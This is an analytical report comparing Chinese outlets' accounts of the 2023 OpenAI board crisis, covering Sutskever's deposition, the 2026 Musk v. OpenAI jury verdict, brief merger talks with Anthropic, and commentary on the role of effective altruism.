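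The two Chinese outlets agree on what the crisis was not about but disagree on nearly everything else. Sun's account focuses on Altman's honesty, and Xinzhiyuan's on Sutskever's pride, largely because they relied on different documents. Sun used the memo Sutskever wrote to get Altman fired, while Xinzhiyuan used an email from Scott, an executive at a company that wanted Altman back.

Sun's version has stronger support because Toner and Murati later said similar things under oath. But the contrast between governance and ideology is too neat, because if Altman misled people about a safety review, the failure of governance was also a failure of safety. Sun was also too confident in describing the crisis's "core truth" while the court was still ordering Sutskever to hand over a separate memo about Brockman and answer more questions.

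In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found against Musk, as Wallstreetcn recalled in a November report on the next lawsuit between the two sides. The jurors had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and whether Altman and others had unjustly enriched themselves, so the trial did not settle why four directors had voted to fire Altman. Musk's lawyers had also picked the exhibits to help their own case, so even someone who read them all would see only part of the story.

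Sun gave most prominence to Sutskever's account of merger talks with Anthropic, which Xinzhiyuan leaves out. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. He said the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began, because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. thezvi noted that Toner has disputed his version.

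The same commentator shares the view that the firing was mostly about lying and management, and argues that Altman's side scapegoated effective altruism to distract from his conduct. The commentator is sympathetic to the safety movement and so has a reason to want it cleared. The deposition supports part of the argument, since it shows that Sutskever and Murati supplied the case against Altman, and neither of them was known as an effective altruist. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman in the same debate, predicting that history would find him "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most".
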